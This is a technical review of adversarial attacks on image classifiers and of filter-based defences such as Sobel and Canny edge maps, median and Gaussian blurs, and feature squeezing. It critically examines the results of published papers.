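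The Sobel filter has an advantage over a blur against broad, gradual perturbations. It multiplies the amplitude of stripes that repeat every 32 pixels by 1.6, a fifth of its maximum, while the Gaussian blur keeps 99% of the amplitude. However, attacks classed as low-frequency can also contain much finer waves. The low-frequency attacks that Sharma and colleagues used on ImageNet included waves as short as 4.7 pixels, which the Sobel filter multiplies by 7.8, almost its maximum.

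### Thresholds

Many edge detectors add a threshold T and mark a pixel as an edge only if its response exceeds T, which produces a black-and-white map. The 1968 Stanford vision system tested whether G² exceeded a set value, which avoided computing the square root.

With T = 100, the four-pixel stripes disappear from the flat area because their response is 64. They can still change the map near a real edge. An edge 20 grey levels high has a response of 80 and does not appear, but if the attacker aligns the stripes to rise with the edge, the response becomes 80 + 64 = 144 and the edge appears. An edge 30 grey levels high has a response of 120 and normally appears, but stripes that fall where the edge rises reduce the response to 120 − 64 = 56, and the edge disappears. In both cases, a change of 8 grey levels switches pixels between black and white, the largest change possible in such a map.

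Within the limit ε, a perturbation can change G at one pixel by at most 4√5 · ε, or about 72 when ε is 8. With T = 100, responses below 28 always stay black and those above 172 always stay white. Only pixels in between can flip between black and white, which corresponds to straight vertical or horizontal edges between 7 and 43 grey levels high. A threshold should therefore help most with images made up of flat areas and strong outlines, and least with soft shading, fine texture or low contrast.

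Research on a related defence, which rounds pixel values to a few fixed levels, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), rounding works when the attack cannot change the rounded image much and the classifier can tolerate the small changes that remain. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) proves that a fixed set of levels guarantees nothing without further assumptions about the images or the model, because adding ε to pixels midway between two levels pushes them to the next level.

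Creating false edges is generally easier than removing strong ones. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019), attacks with ε = 16 on an edge-detection neural network were better at activating pixels that were not edges than at suppressing real edges. The attacks typically failed on clear, high-contrast outlines and succeeded where the detector needed more context, such as the boundary between a mountain and the sky.

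The formula for G leads to a similar imbalance in the Sobel filter, even without a threshold. Suppose a perturbation adds 64 to Gy. In a flat area, G rises from 0 to 64. On a vertical edge with Gx = 400, it rises only from 400 to √(400² + 64²), or about 405.

### The Canny detector

John Canny's 1986 edge detector builds on gradients like these and is a common choice when a system needs thin, clean lines. Birchfield describes four steps:

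1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter to reduce noise.
2. Compute the strength and direction of the gradient, usually with the Sobel kernels.
3. Keep a pixel only if its response is the highest along the gradient direction, which reduces each broad ridge to a line one pixel wide.
4. Apply two thresholds. Pixels above the high one are edges, and pixels below the low one are not. Those in between count only if they connect to a definite edge.

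The initial blur changes which stripes are most effective. With a standard deviation of one pixel, it cuts the Sobel response to the four-pixel stripes from 64 to about 19, while the response to a real edge falls by only about a third. An attacker who knows this can use wider stripes, because the blur and the Sobel filter together respond most strongly to waves that repeat about every seven pixels. A wave of that width with amplitude 8 gives a response of about 34.

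The last step can spread a small change along a whole line. If one pixel rises above the high threshold, all the weaker pixels connected to it can appear too. If one pixel in a faint line falls below the low threshold, the rest of the line can lose its connection to the definite edge and disappear. Changing the thresholds does not solve the problem. Birchfield shows that on a noisy picture, low thresholds leave many false fragments and high ones remove faint but real detail. In a University of Edinburgh guide's example of the plain Sobel filter, no single threshold both removes all the noise and keeps a closed outline.

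In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) applied FGSM to brain scans and found that the perturbation was almost impossible to see in the scans but clearer in their Canny edge maps. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial* (2021) proposes a modified detector, Robust Canny, to reduce the Canny detector's sensitivity to perturbations.

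## Do classifiers that see edges resist attack better?

Several defences train the classifier on edges instead of whole photographs. The usual argument is that people recognize objects mainly by shape, whereas convolutional networks seem to rely more on texture, such as fur or wood grain. An attacker can alter fine texture without visibly changing an outline, so a network that has to use outlines should be harder to mislead. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) builds two defences on this argument, and *ShapePuri* (2026) starts from the same contrast between people and networks.

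Some researchers dispute the premise that CNNs favour texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Burgert and colleagues titled *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A preference for shape may also not be enough to resist attack. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) found that networks that had learned to favour shape were still vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a network on many images, though the perturbations exploited different features.

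An edge filter is a stricter measure than such training, because it removes most of the texture before the classifier receives the image.

### SSCNets: an image masked by its own edges

The main defence to use Sobel filtering is a layer that Ali, Khalid and colleagues (2018) describe in *SSCNets*. It uses the edges as a mask for the original picture:

1. Convolve the image X with an edge kernel, which gives a single greyscale edge image E.
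2. Pass E through a steep sigmoid, a function that returns nearly 0 below a threshold and nearly 1 above it. The result is the mask S.
3. Multiply each colour channel of the image by the mask, I = X × S.

The threshold is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with an edge response of 0.30 keeps its colour, and a pixel with a response of 0.05 turns black, so the classifier receives strips of the original picture along its stronger edges. In a preliminary trial, the mask improved accuracy under attack but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, so Ali and colleagues trained the network only on masked clean images.

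The table gives their results for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is FGSM, and the white-box attacker knows both the network and the mask.

| | VGG-16 alone | VGG-16 with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy under white-box attack | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy under transfer attack | 28% | 44% |

The mask nearly doubled accuracy under the white-box attack but lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, and the attack still succeeded on most images.

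The white-box gain depends on the threshold. Ali and colleagues also fed the network the output of four edge kernels, including Sobel and Prewitt, without a threshold. These filters made transfer attacks less successful but did not help against white-box attacks. A linear filter is in effect one more layer of the network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it.

The mask multiplies a perturbation by almost zero in flat areas and by almost one along strong edges, so a perturbation on a strong edge reaches the classifier at nearly full strength. An attacker can also try to raise the mask's value in a flat area. With the paper's listed Sobel weights, the four-pixel stripes from the previous section produce a response of 64 grey levels, or 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.11. A pixel of brightness 150 could then jump from 0 to about 150 in the classifier's input.

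FGSM may miss this opportunity because a steep sigmoid is almost flat except near its threshold, so the gradient gives little indication that a larger change would open the mask. Ali and colleagues chose differentiable filters to avoid misleading results of this kind, but a differentiable function can still have a gradient close to zero almost everywhere. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the protection.

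Their other tests support the same conclusion. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly changes the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer. The mask did not give promising results against a white-box JSMA, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the attack's many steps. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack had to make more visible changes, mostly around edges.

Ali and colleagues also varied the threshold, using FGSM with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A higher threshold forces the network to learn from stronger edges, which at first improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. If the threshold is too high, the image loses so much information that accuracy under attack falls as well. They are inconsistent about where this happens, writing in one sentence that robustness rises up to a threshold of 0.4 and in another that it falls steeply well above 0.1. They judged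 the best range to be 0.1 to 0.2.

The final test was the boundary attack, which uses only the system's predictions. It starts from an image that the system misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. With up to 25,000 queries per image, it succeeded on all ten test images, with and without the mask. The average "L2-norm" of the perturbations was 789 with the mask and 178 without it, a ratio of 4.4. The paper defines this quantity as the sum of the squared changes, without the square root, so the Euclidean distances are about 28 and 13, a ratio of about 2.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a distance of 28 is only about half a grey level per value.

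### Edge maps instead of photographs

Borji tested the simpler idea of giving the classifier only an edge map. For each of ten datasets, he trained one classifier on images and another on edge maps. The table shows results for eight of the datasets, with ordinary training and a 40-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Borji used the Sobel edge detector for the dog breeds and Canny for every other dataset.

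| Dataset | Image classifier, clean | Image classifier, attacked | Edge classifier, clean | Edge classifier, edges of attacked image | Edge classifier, perturbation added to edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.3% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 92.3% |
| German traffic signs | 95.5% | 18.9% | 93.8% | 50.1% | 61.8% |
| Icons | 93.0% | 34.1% | 88.3% | 70.6% | 42.3% |
| Dogs and cats | 86.3% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 62.4% |
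| Ten ImageNet classes (Imagenette) | 96.9% | 5.2% | 78.0% | 60.1% | 6.4% |
| Dog breeds (Sobel) | 89.9% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 1.8% | 49.0% | 25.9% | 7.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 53.1% | 1.9% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 0.7% |

When Borji extracted edges from perturbed images, the edge classifier did better than the image classifier on every dataset. However, these attacks were designed without accounting for the edge filter.

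The loss in clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. Edges alone were nearly enough to classify digits and traffic signs, and even to tell dogs from cats. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points, even though Borji had enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels to help the edge detector. He suggests cluttered backgrounds as one reason for the poor results on TinyImageNet.

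Borji tested a Sobel-based classifier against PGD on only one dataset, which contains dog breeds. The attack made it misclassify two thirds of the images it had classified correctly, even though the attacker had ignored the filter. Breeds often have similar outlines and differ in their coats, so they are hard to tell apart by their edges.

### Adding an edge map to the image

To avoid losing so much information, Borji's main defence keeps the photograph and adds the edge map as an extra channel. He combined this with adversarial training. Before each classification, the system replaces the edge map it received with a new one computed from the photograph.

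On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained image classifier was 80.7% accurate on clean images and 45.0% accurate under PGD with ε = 8/255. With the extra Canny channel, it reached 83.4% and 66.1%. At ε = 32/255, the channel raised accuracy under attack from 5.6% to 39.2%. Borji compares the edge map to a checksum (a short code that reveals whether data has changed), because the network learns to rely on it when the other channels are misleading.

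Much of this gain may come from a misdirected attack. PGD perturbed the edge map along with the picture, but the defence then replaced the perturbed edge map with a new one. When the defence kept the perturbed edge map, the same network's accuracy was only 15.5%. The network had learned to depend on a channel that this attacker could not control. An attacker who knew about the replacement would perturb only the picture.

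Borji's boundary attack test has a similar problem. On 500 MNIST digits, a network with an added edge channel was 0% accurate against the attack, but 94.5% accurate once the system recomputed the edges. A boundary attack on the complete system would end with an image that the complete system misclassifies, so the 94.5% measures accuracy on images made to fool the network without edge recomputation.

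Borji also replaced Canny with Sobel on CIFAR-10, using FGSM for both training and testing. He found no significant difference between the two detectors. The comparison with the plain image classifier is less flattering to both:

| Input to the adversarially trained network | Clean, trained at ε = 8 | Attacked, ε = 8 | Clean, trained at ε = 32 | Attacked, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86.9% | 66.8% | 85.5% | 55.3% |
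| Image and Canny edges | 84.8% | 69.6% | 83.5% | 55.3% |
| Image and Sobel edges | 85.8% | 68.5% | 84.2% | 55.8% |

The Sobel channel raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 points at the smaller perturbation size and 0.5 at the larger, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Almost all the robustness came from adversarial training. The Sobel channel helped more on the dog breeds, where it raised accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255 from 28.6% to 39.3%, although the test set had only 356 images and the attack again did not account for the filter.

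### Medical images

Kansana and colleagues report some of the largest gains in robustness from training on edge maps. They trained six networks to recognize tumours in brain scans and repeated the experiment with 1,823 chest X-rays of healthy people and patients with COVID-19 or other viral infections. They trained one version of each network on the original images and another on Canny edge maps, then attacked both with FGSM, using ε = 0.015 on the brain scans. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for five of the six networks.

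| Network | Brain scans, images | Brain scans, edges | X-rays, images | X-rays, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 97% → 56% | 95% → 86% | 92% → 68% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet50 | 79% → 67% | 82% → 66% | 75% → 30% | 87% → 82% |
| VGG16 | 85% → 22% | 77% → 73% | 89% → 12% | 86% → 72% |
| InceptionV3 | 94% → 11% | 89% → 29% | 95% → 7% | 90% → 55% |
| DenseNet | 93% → 8% | 84% → 40% | 93% → 8% | 86% → 52% |

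Every network in the table except ResNet50 on brain scans was much more accurate under attack when it classified edge maps. But Kansana and colleagues appear to have added the perturbation to the edge map, after running the Canny detector. They describe computing the noise on the edge-trained model, and their illustrations show a clean edge map next to an almost identical adversarial one.

Adding the noise after edge detection makes the test much easier for the defence. Every pixel in a Canny map is either black (0) or white (1). Adding 0.015 to a black pixel turns it very slightly grey, and rounding would restore it exactly. An attacker who alters the scan before edge detection can change a pixel in the map from 0 to 1, which is why noise computed on the original scans was clearly visible in their edge maps.

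Their results therefore suggest that networks trained on line drawings tolerate faint grey noise in those drawings, but the results do not measure how well a Canny filter protects a network from a perturbed scan. The tolerance also depends on the attack and the images. In Borji's experiment, PGD perturbations of 8/255 in the edge map reduced accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes from 78.0% to 6.4%.

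Kansana and colleagues also retrained the networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. For the small network on brain scans, accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 74% with the original images, and from 86% to 91% with edges.

### Attacks through a copy of the edge detector

The Canny detector makes yes-or-no decisions, which provide no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack, so an attacker who wants to include the detector in the attack needs a smooth approximation of it. Borji tried two ways of approximating it.

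In one experiment, he used HED, a differentiable neural network that detects edges. He trained a classifier on HED's edge maps of the ten ImageNet classes and attacked the two together with five-step PGD. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.3%. He then passed the same perturbed images through Canny and a classifier trained on Canny edges, whose accuracy fell from 76.7% to 54.8%. With FGSM, it fell to 54.2%.

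In the other experiment, Borji trained a small network to imitate Canny's output on MNIST. The attacks were again very effective against the imitation but transferred poorly to Canny itself. He attributes this to Canny's binary output, but the imitations could also have been poor. Borji notes that HED's edge maps look quite different from Canny's, and attacks built on a closer substitute might do more damage.

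Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) built a closer approximation of the Canny edge detector for *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* They replaced only the steps of Canny that have no useful gradient and attacked the detector and classifier together. The table gives their results on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with ε = 25/255. RCF is another neural edge detector.

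| Edge detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2% | 50.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Canny | 88.3% | 67.0% | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| Robust Canny | 87.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 76.8% |

A classifier using ordinary Canny edges lost more than half its accuracy under attack, but still did far better than a network trained on the original images, which was 0.5% accurate under the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues' Robust Canny sets all weak gradients to zero immediately after the Sobel step, before Canny thins the edges into lines. They also found that a stronger initial blur and higher thresholds improved robustness but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

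Sun and colleagues then compared edge classifiers with adversarial training on five datasets. Robust Canny was enough for the clothing dataset and for CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. It removed too much detail from CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, so for these they combined its edges with edges from a small trained network. On CIFAR-10, Robust Canny alone gave 67.9% clean accuracy and 36.3% accuracy under attack, while the network's edges alone gave 87.1% clean accuracy and 0.8% under attack. The accuracies under attack below are for 40-step PGD.

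| Dataset | ε | Edges, clean | Edges, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 25/255 | 87.0% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 8/255 | 94.5% | 82.8% | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.2% | 33.1% | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 48.2% | 19.5% | 48.1% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 64.1% | 22.7% | 55.5% | 30.2% |

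This is the best evidence for edge-based classifiers, because they still classified many images correctly when the attacker accounted for the edge detector. They matched or beat adversarial training on images with clear outlines. On the three datasets with more cluttered images, they were more accurate than adversarial training on clean images but less robust to attack.

More PGD steps or a better approximation of the edge detector would probably lower the edge classifiers' accuracy further, because it was still dropping quickly as steps were added. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 40 steps reduced it from 45.3% to 33.1%, whereas the adversarially trained network lost less than two points. On ImageNet, the edge classifier lost 8.5 points and the adversarially trained network lost 0.3.

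Borji also tried to restore the missing texture, as did Sun and colleagues. Both trained a generative network to turn an edge map back into a picture and then classified that picture. For Sun and colleagues, this raised accuracy under attack from 82.8% to 84.6% on the portraits and from 33.1% to 37.2% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 19.5% to 13.6% on TinyImageNet. Borji's generated CIFAR-10 pictures were poor, and clean accuracy fell.

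### Edge filters as a weapon

An edge filter can also create adversarial examples. Warnecke and Rieck started from research on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's answer. These maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. Under certain conditions they are also equivalent to the gradient of the network's score with respect to the image, which is what FGSM uses. If edge maps resemble saliency maps and saliency maps resemble gradients, an edge map may serve as a rough substitute for the gradient. The attacker then needs no access to the model:

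δ = −μ · G(x)

Here G(x) is the Sobel gradient magnitude and μ sets the strength of the attack. G is a crude substitute because it shows where a change might matter but, since it is never negative, not whether to make a pixel lighter or darker. Adding the edges worked almost as well as subtracting them.

Warnecke and Rieck trained filters for the same purpose on 3,000 images. Each filter has one small kernel per colour channel and uses the signed result of the convolution instead of its magnitude. Training requires access to a model, but the trained filter can then perturb any image in a single pass. Warnecke and Rieck measured these success rates on ImageNet pictures, with typical changes of about 25 grey levels. The Sobel figures for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are estimates based on their statement that a learned filter did about two and three times as well, respectively.

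| Filter | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Sobel | 27% | about 23% | about 11% |
| Learned, 3×3 | 80% | 51% | 31% |
| Learned, 5×5 | 94% | 68% | 48% |

Compared with the plain Sobel attack, random noise of equal strength did better on VGG-13, about equally well on ResNet-50, and only slightly worse on Inception-V3. Warnecke and Rieck caution that the noise altered every pixel, while the Sobel attack altered mostly those at edges.

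The learned filters are a greater concern for a defender because they transfer well. At this strength, a 3×3 filter trained on one of the three networks was 69% to 102% as successful as a filter trained on the network under attack. At about a third of the strength, 39% of the successful attacks with a 5×5 filter on ResNet-50 made the network classify the picture as "window screen", which suggests the filter had added a fine mesh to the picture.

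All three networks were trained on photographs, so these results do not show how a classifier trained on edge maps would respond. They are more relevant to the SSCNets mask, which gives the classifier the original pixels at strong edges. A perturbation concentrated in those pixels would reach the classifier almost unchanged.

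## How do blurring and median filters perform?

A blurred or median-filtered image still looks like a photograph, unlike an edge map, so the classifier needs no retraining. This makes these filters a natural baseline for judging Sobel filtering. In nearly all the experiments below, the attackers computed their perturbations without taking any filter into account.

### The median and bilateral filters

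The median filter sorts the pixel values in a small window and keeps the middle one. In the earlier patch with one bright pixel, the middle value is 100, so the spike disappears instead of spreading to its neighbours. The median also keeps a straight edge between 100 and 200 sharp, because at least six of the nine pixels in each window are on the same side of the edge as the centre pixel.

This majority rule is a weakness when the attacker changes every pixel. A 3×3 average shrinks the earlier chessboard of +9 and −9 to +1 and −1, but on a flat area a 3×3 median filter leaves it intact because most pixels in each window share the centre pixel's sign. If the signs are random, the majority matches the centre pixel 64% of the time. For the linear classifier with independent weights, the attack then keeps 27% of its original effect after the median filter, compared with 11% after the average.

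The bilateral filter is a weighted average that gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. The weight of pixel q in the new value of pixel p is

w(p, q) = exp(−distance² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(I_p − I_q)² / 2σᵣ²)

where I is brightness, and σₛ and σᵣ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with the difference in brightness. If σᵣ is 20 grey levels, a difference of 4 reduces a neighbour's weight by only 2%, while a difference of 100 reduces it almost to zero. The filter therefore smooths within regions but not across their edges.

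Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, used a bilateral filter to restore the original prediction for 94% to 99% of attacked ImageNet pictures. However, they tuned the settings by hand for each picture, which an operator cannot do without knowing the right answer. They then trained a small network to choose the settings from the picture and its Sobel gradients. With this network, Inception V3's accuracy under PGD rose from 0.2% to 71.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. They had trained the small network on examples of the other five attacks in the test, but not on PGD.

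Stalder and colleagues found that a bilateral filter alone helped only against some attacks, and they needed added noise for their best results.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) made simple filters a well-known defence with *Feature Squeezing*. They reasoned that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. They tested median smoothing, reduced colour depth, and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area.

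Reducing a channel to 4 bits leaves 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. If pixel values are evenly spread and an attacker adds 2 to every pixel, about 2 in 17 pixels round to the next level and the rest round to the same level as before. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels, but the average change is still 2. Rounding works much better on handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or white and a moderate change does not alter the rounded value. With only two levels, accuracy on digits under one attack rose from 0% to 100%.

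The table shows results on ImageNet for MobileNet, a compact network for phones. For each attack, Xu and colleagues used 100 images that the network had classified correctly. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary. The two Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks search for the smallest perturbation that produces a confident error, measured by either its ℓ2 norm or the number of pixels changed.

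| Filter | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W, ℓ2 | C&W, few pixels | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 11% | 10% | 0% | 69.7% |
| 4-bit colour | 5% | 4% | 44% | 84% | 38% | 68.0% |
| Median, 2×2 | 22% | 28% | 72% | 81% | 85% | 65.4% |
| Median, 3×3 | 33% | 41% | 66% | 77% | 81% | 62.1% |
| Non-local means | 10% | 25% | 57% | 87% | 43% | 65.4% |

The median filter did best against the attack that changes only a few pixels, which produces isolated spikes. All the filters did worst against FGSM and its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks are harder to filter because they make larger changes. The average ℓ2 norms of their perturbations were 3.0 and 1.4, compared with 0.7 for the C&W ℓ2 attack in the table. An attack designed to find the smallest sufficient change leaves the image just past the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance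 can push it back.

### Gaussian blur compared with the median

*Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Jalalpour and Feng, 2021) compared several filters on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows accuracy under attack for two networks.

| Filter | Inception-v3, DeepFool | Inception-v3, repeated FGSM | ResNet50, DeepFool | ResNet50, repeated FGSM |
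|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 4-bit colour | 73.3% | 12.7% | 77.9% | 5.4% |
| Median, 3×3 | 79.2% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 19.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 88.5% | 35.8% | 91.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 88.3% | 76.5% | 88.7% | 77.2% |

Every filter undid most of the DeepFool attacks, but only the Gaussian blur undid most of the repeated FGSM attacks. The blur had a larger window than the median, which may partly explain its lead. The ranking also fits the arithmetic above, since averaging cancels changes of opposite sign, while the median selects one of them. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks that locate forged parts of images. Gaussian blur helped, but JPEG compression, resizing and added noise helped only marginally. All four operations made the networks less accurate on clean images.

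Wang and colleagues also used Canny edges to vary the strength of the blur across the image, as earlier researchers had done with Sobel edges. This raised Inception-v3's accuracy under repeated FGSM to 81.9%, but the same setting did slightly worse than a plain blur against DeepFool on ResNet50.

The closest result for Sobel filtering is the 25% accuracy under PGD in Borji's test on dog breeds. The images and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the blur results came from classifiers that had not been retrained.

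### The NIPS 2017 competition

A median filter also did well in a public contest that Google Brain organized for the NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels but could not probe the defences. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and tested every defence on the resulting images.

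Yerkebulan Berdibekov's entry passed each image through a 2×2 median filter and averaged the outputs of several adversarially trained networks. It came fourth of 107 with a score of 91.2%, compared with 77.3% for an adversarially trained network without a filter. Its accuracy against the most effective single attack was 29.2%, the best worst-case result among the top five.

The filter's effect depended heavily on the networks it was used with. Berdibekov computed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels on four adversarially trained networks. Together, the four misclassified every image without the filter and 39% with it. When he computed the attack on ordinary networks instead, the filter raised the adversarially trained networks' error rate from 29% to 35%. An attack computed on an ordinary Inception-v3 network made it misclassify every image, with or without the filter. Berdibekov speculated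 that the filter was not really removing the perturbation.

Some competitors learned to smooth their perturbations, and the smoothed perturbations fooled smoothing defences up to 50–60% of the time. This is consistent with a later result, in which Sharma and colleagues succeeded against the same entry with low-frequency attacks.

### Six filters on three networks

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters also protect the compact networks in cameras and other small devices. It compared ResNet50 with two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which use depthwise-separable convolutions that filter each channel separately and then mix the results. The test used 500 Tiny ImageNet pictures that all three networks classified correctly, FGSM perturbations of four sizes, and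 six filters.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that each filter reversed at the smallest perturbation size, ε = 0.001, for one setting of each filter. The last column shows how much clean accuracy EfficientNetB0 lost.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0, clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 43.0 points |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 21.2 points |
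| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 36.8 points |
| Median, 5×5 | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 44.8 points |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 19.6 points |
| Halve the size, then enlarge | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 26.6 points |

No filter reversed more than 0.6% of the attacks on EfficientNetB0 at any setting. At larger perturbation sizes, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. Milder filters lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy less, by 8.2 points for a Gaussian blur with σ = 0.5, 9.0 for JPEG at quality 90, and 10.8 for 6-bit colour. The average loss over all 14 settings in the paper's table is 23.1 points, although the text gives it as 24.1.

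Mukta and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to depthwise-separable convolutions and write that nobody had tested filters on networks that use them. But Xu and colleagues had tested median filters on MobileNet, which uses these convolutions, and the filters restored 22% to 33% of its FGSM images at a perturbation size of about two grey levels. The three networks also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

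The EfficientNetB0 results have a more serious problem. Mukta and colleagues measured how far images had changed with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the typical (root-mean-square) error in grey levels. For EfficientNetB0 the PSNR was 4.56 dB at every perturbation size, which corresponds to an error of about 151 grey levels. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 should change pixels by a grey level at most. Mukta and colleagues blame the network's internal input scaling and exclude its image-quality scores, but keep its recovery rates.

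Mukta and colleagues describe inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, but EfficientNet expects pixel values from 0 to 255 and rescales them itself, according to *application_efficientnet* in the documentation for Keras, the software library they used. This internal rescaling cannot affect a comparison between images outside the network. The clean images must have been in a usable form, since the network classified up to 91.8% of them correctly after filtering. If the attacked images had the wrong scale, the network could not have recognized them with any filter, which would explain both the 100% attack success at the smallest size and the near-zero recovery. Until someone repeats the test, the 0.6% figure is weak evidence about filters.

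### Why image quality did not predict success

Mukta and colleagues found no significant correlation between PSNR, which measures how close a filtered image is to the original, and recovery of the right answer, either for ResNet50 (−0.31, p = 0.28) or for MobileNetV2 (0.09, p = 0.76). They call this a statistical disproof of a link, but with so few filter settings, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

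Another reason to distrust the PSNR score is that it mostly measures the filter's own changes when the perturbation is small. At the smallest perturbation size, attacked images had a PSNR of 51 dB, an error of about 0.7 grey levels. Filtering lowered the PSNR to between 34 and 38 dB, an error of 3 to 5 grey levels, so the filters changed the images much more than the attack had. For 4-bit colour, the measured error was 4.9 grey levels, the same as rounding to levels 17 apart produces on its own (17/√12 = 4.9), so the perturbation contributed almost nothing to the score. PSNR also ignores the direction of a change, which largely determines its effect on the classifier.

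Mukta and colleagues' composite score has the same flaw. Half of it measures recovery and half measures image quality, so a filter that did nothing would score about 0.50. The worst filters on ResNet50 scored 0.55 and the best 0.70.

### Filters as detectors

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a single filter as a defence. Their main proposal was to classify each image twice, before and after filtering, and reject it if the two answers differ too much. The classifier returns a probability for every class, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences:

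score = ‖g(x) − g(F(x))‖₁

If the original image gets 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the filtered one gets 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean training images exceeded it.

| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | Clean images rejected | FGSM attacks detected |
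|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 43.4% |

The false alarms matter because most images in ordinary use are clean. If one image in 1,000 carried an attack, the ImageNet detector would reject about 83 clean images per 1,000 and catch less than one attack on average.

Mukta and colleagues propose the same method for compact networks, arguing that filters change EfficientNetB0's predictions on clean images but not on attacked ones. However, this detector rejects images whose predictions change. The 5×5 median changed the predicted class of 44.8% of clean images, so the detector would tend to reject clean images and accept attacked ones. The opposite rule, rejecting images whose class stays the same, would reject the other 55.2% of clean images. Mukta and colleagues also did not measure the detection score itself.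 They counted only the attacked images that returned to the correct class, so they would have missed any that moved from one wrong class to another.

The filters take very little time. On an ordinary processor, colour reduction took 0.02 milliseconds per image, Gaussian blur 0.15 and JPEG compression 0.74. Classification took 390 milliseconds with MobileNetV2, about 404 with EfficientNetB0 and 844 with ResNet50. But detection requires a second classification, which roughly doubles the total time.

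### What a test with an uninformed attacker can show

A filter that fails against attacks that ignore it will also fail against an attacker who knows about it and has the same perturbation limit, because that attacker can use the same attacks. Good accuracy against these attacks doesn't show how far accuracy would fall against an informed attacker.

Mukta and colleagues go further and argue that a filter that fails against FGSM, the weakest attack, will fail against every stronger one. This does not hold when the attacker doesn't know about the filter. In Xu and colleagues' test, the 3×3 median filter restored 33% of FGSM images but 77% of those from the more sophisticated C&W ℓ2 attack. A fair test needs several attacks and perturbation sizes, including attacks that do not stop just beyond the decision boundary.

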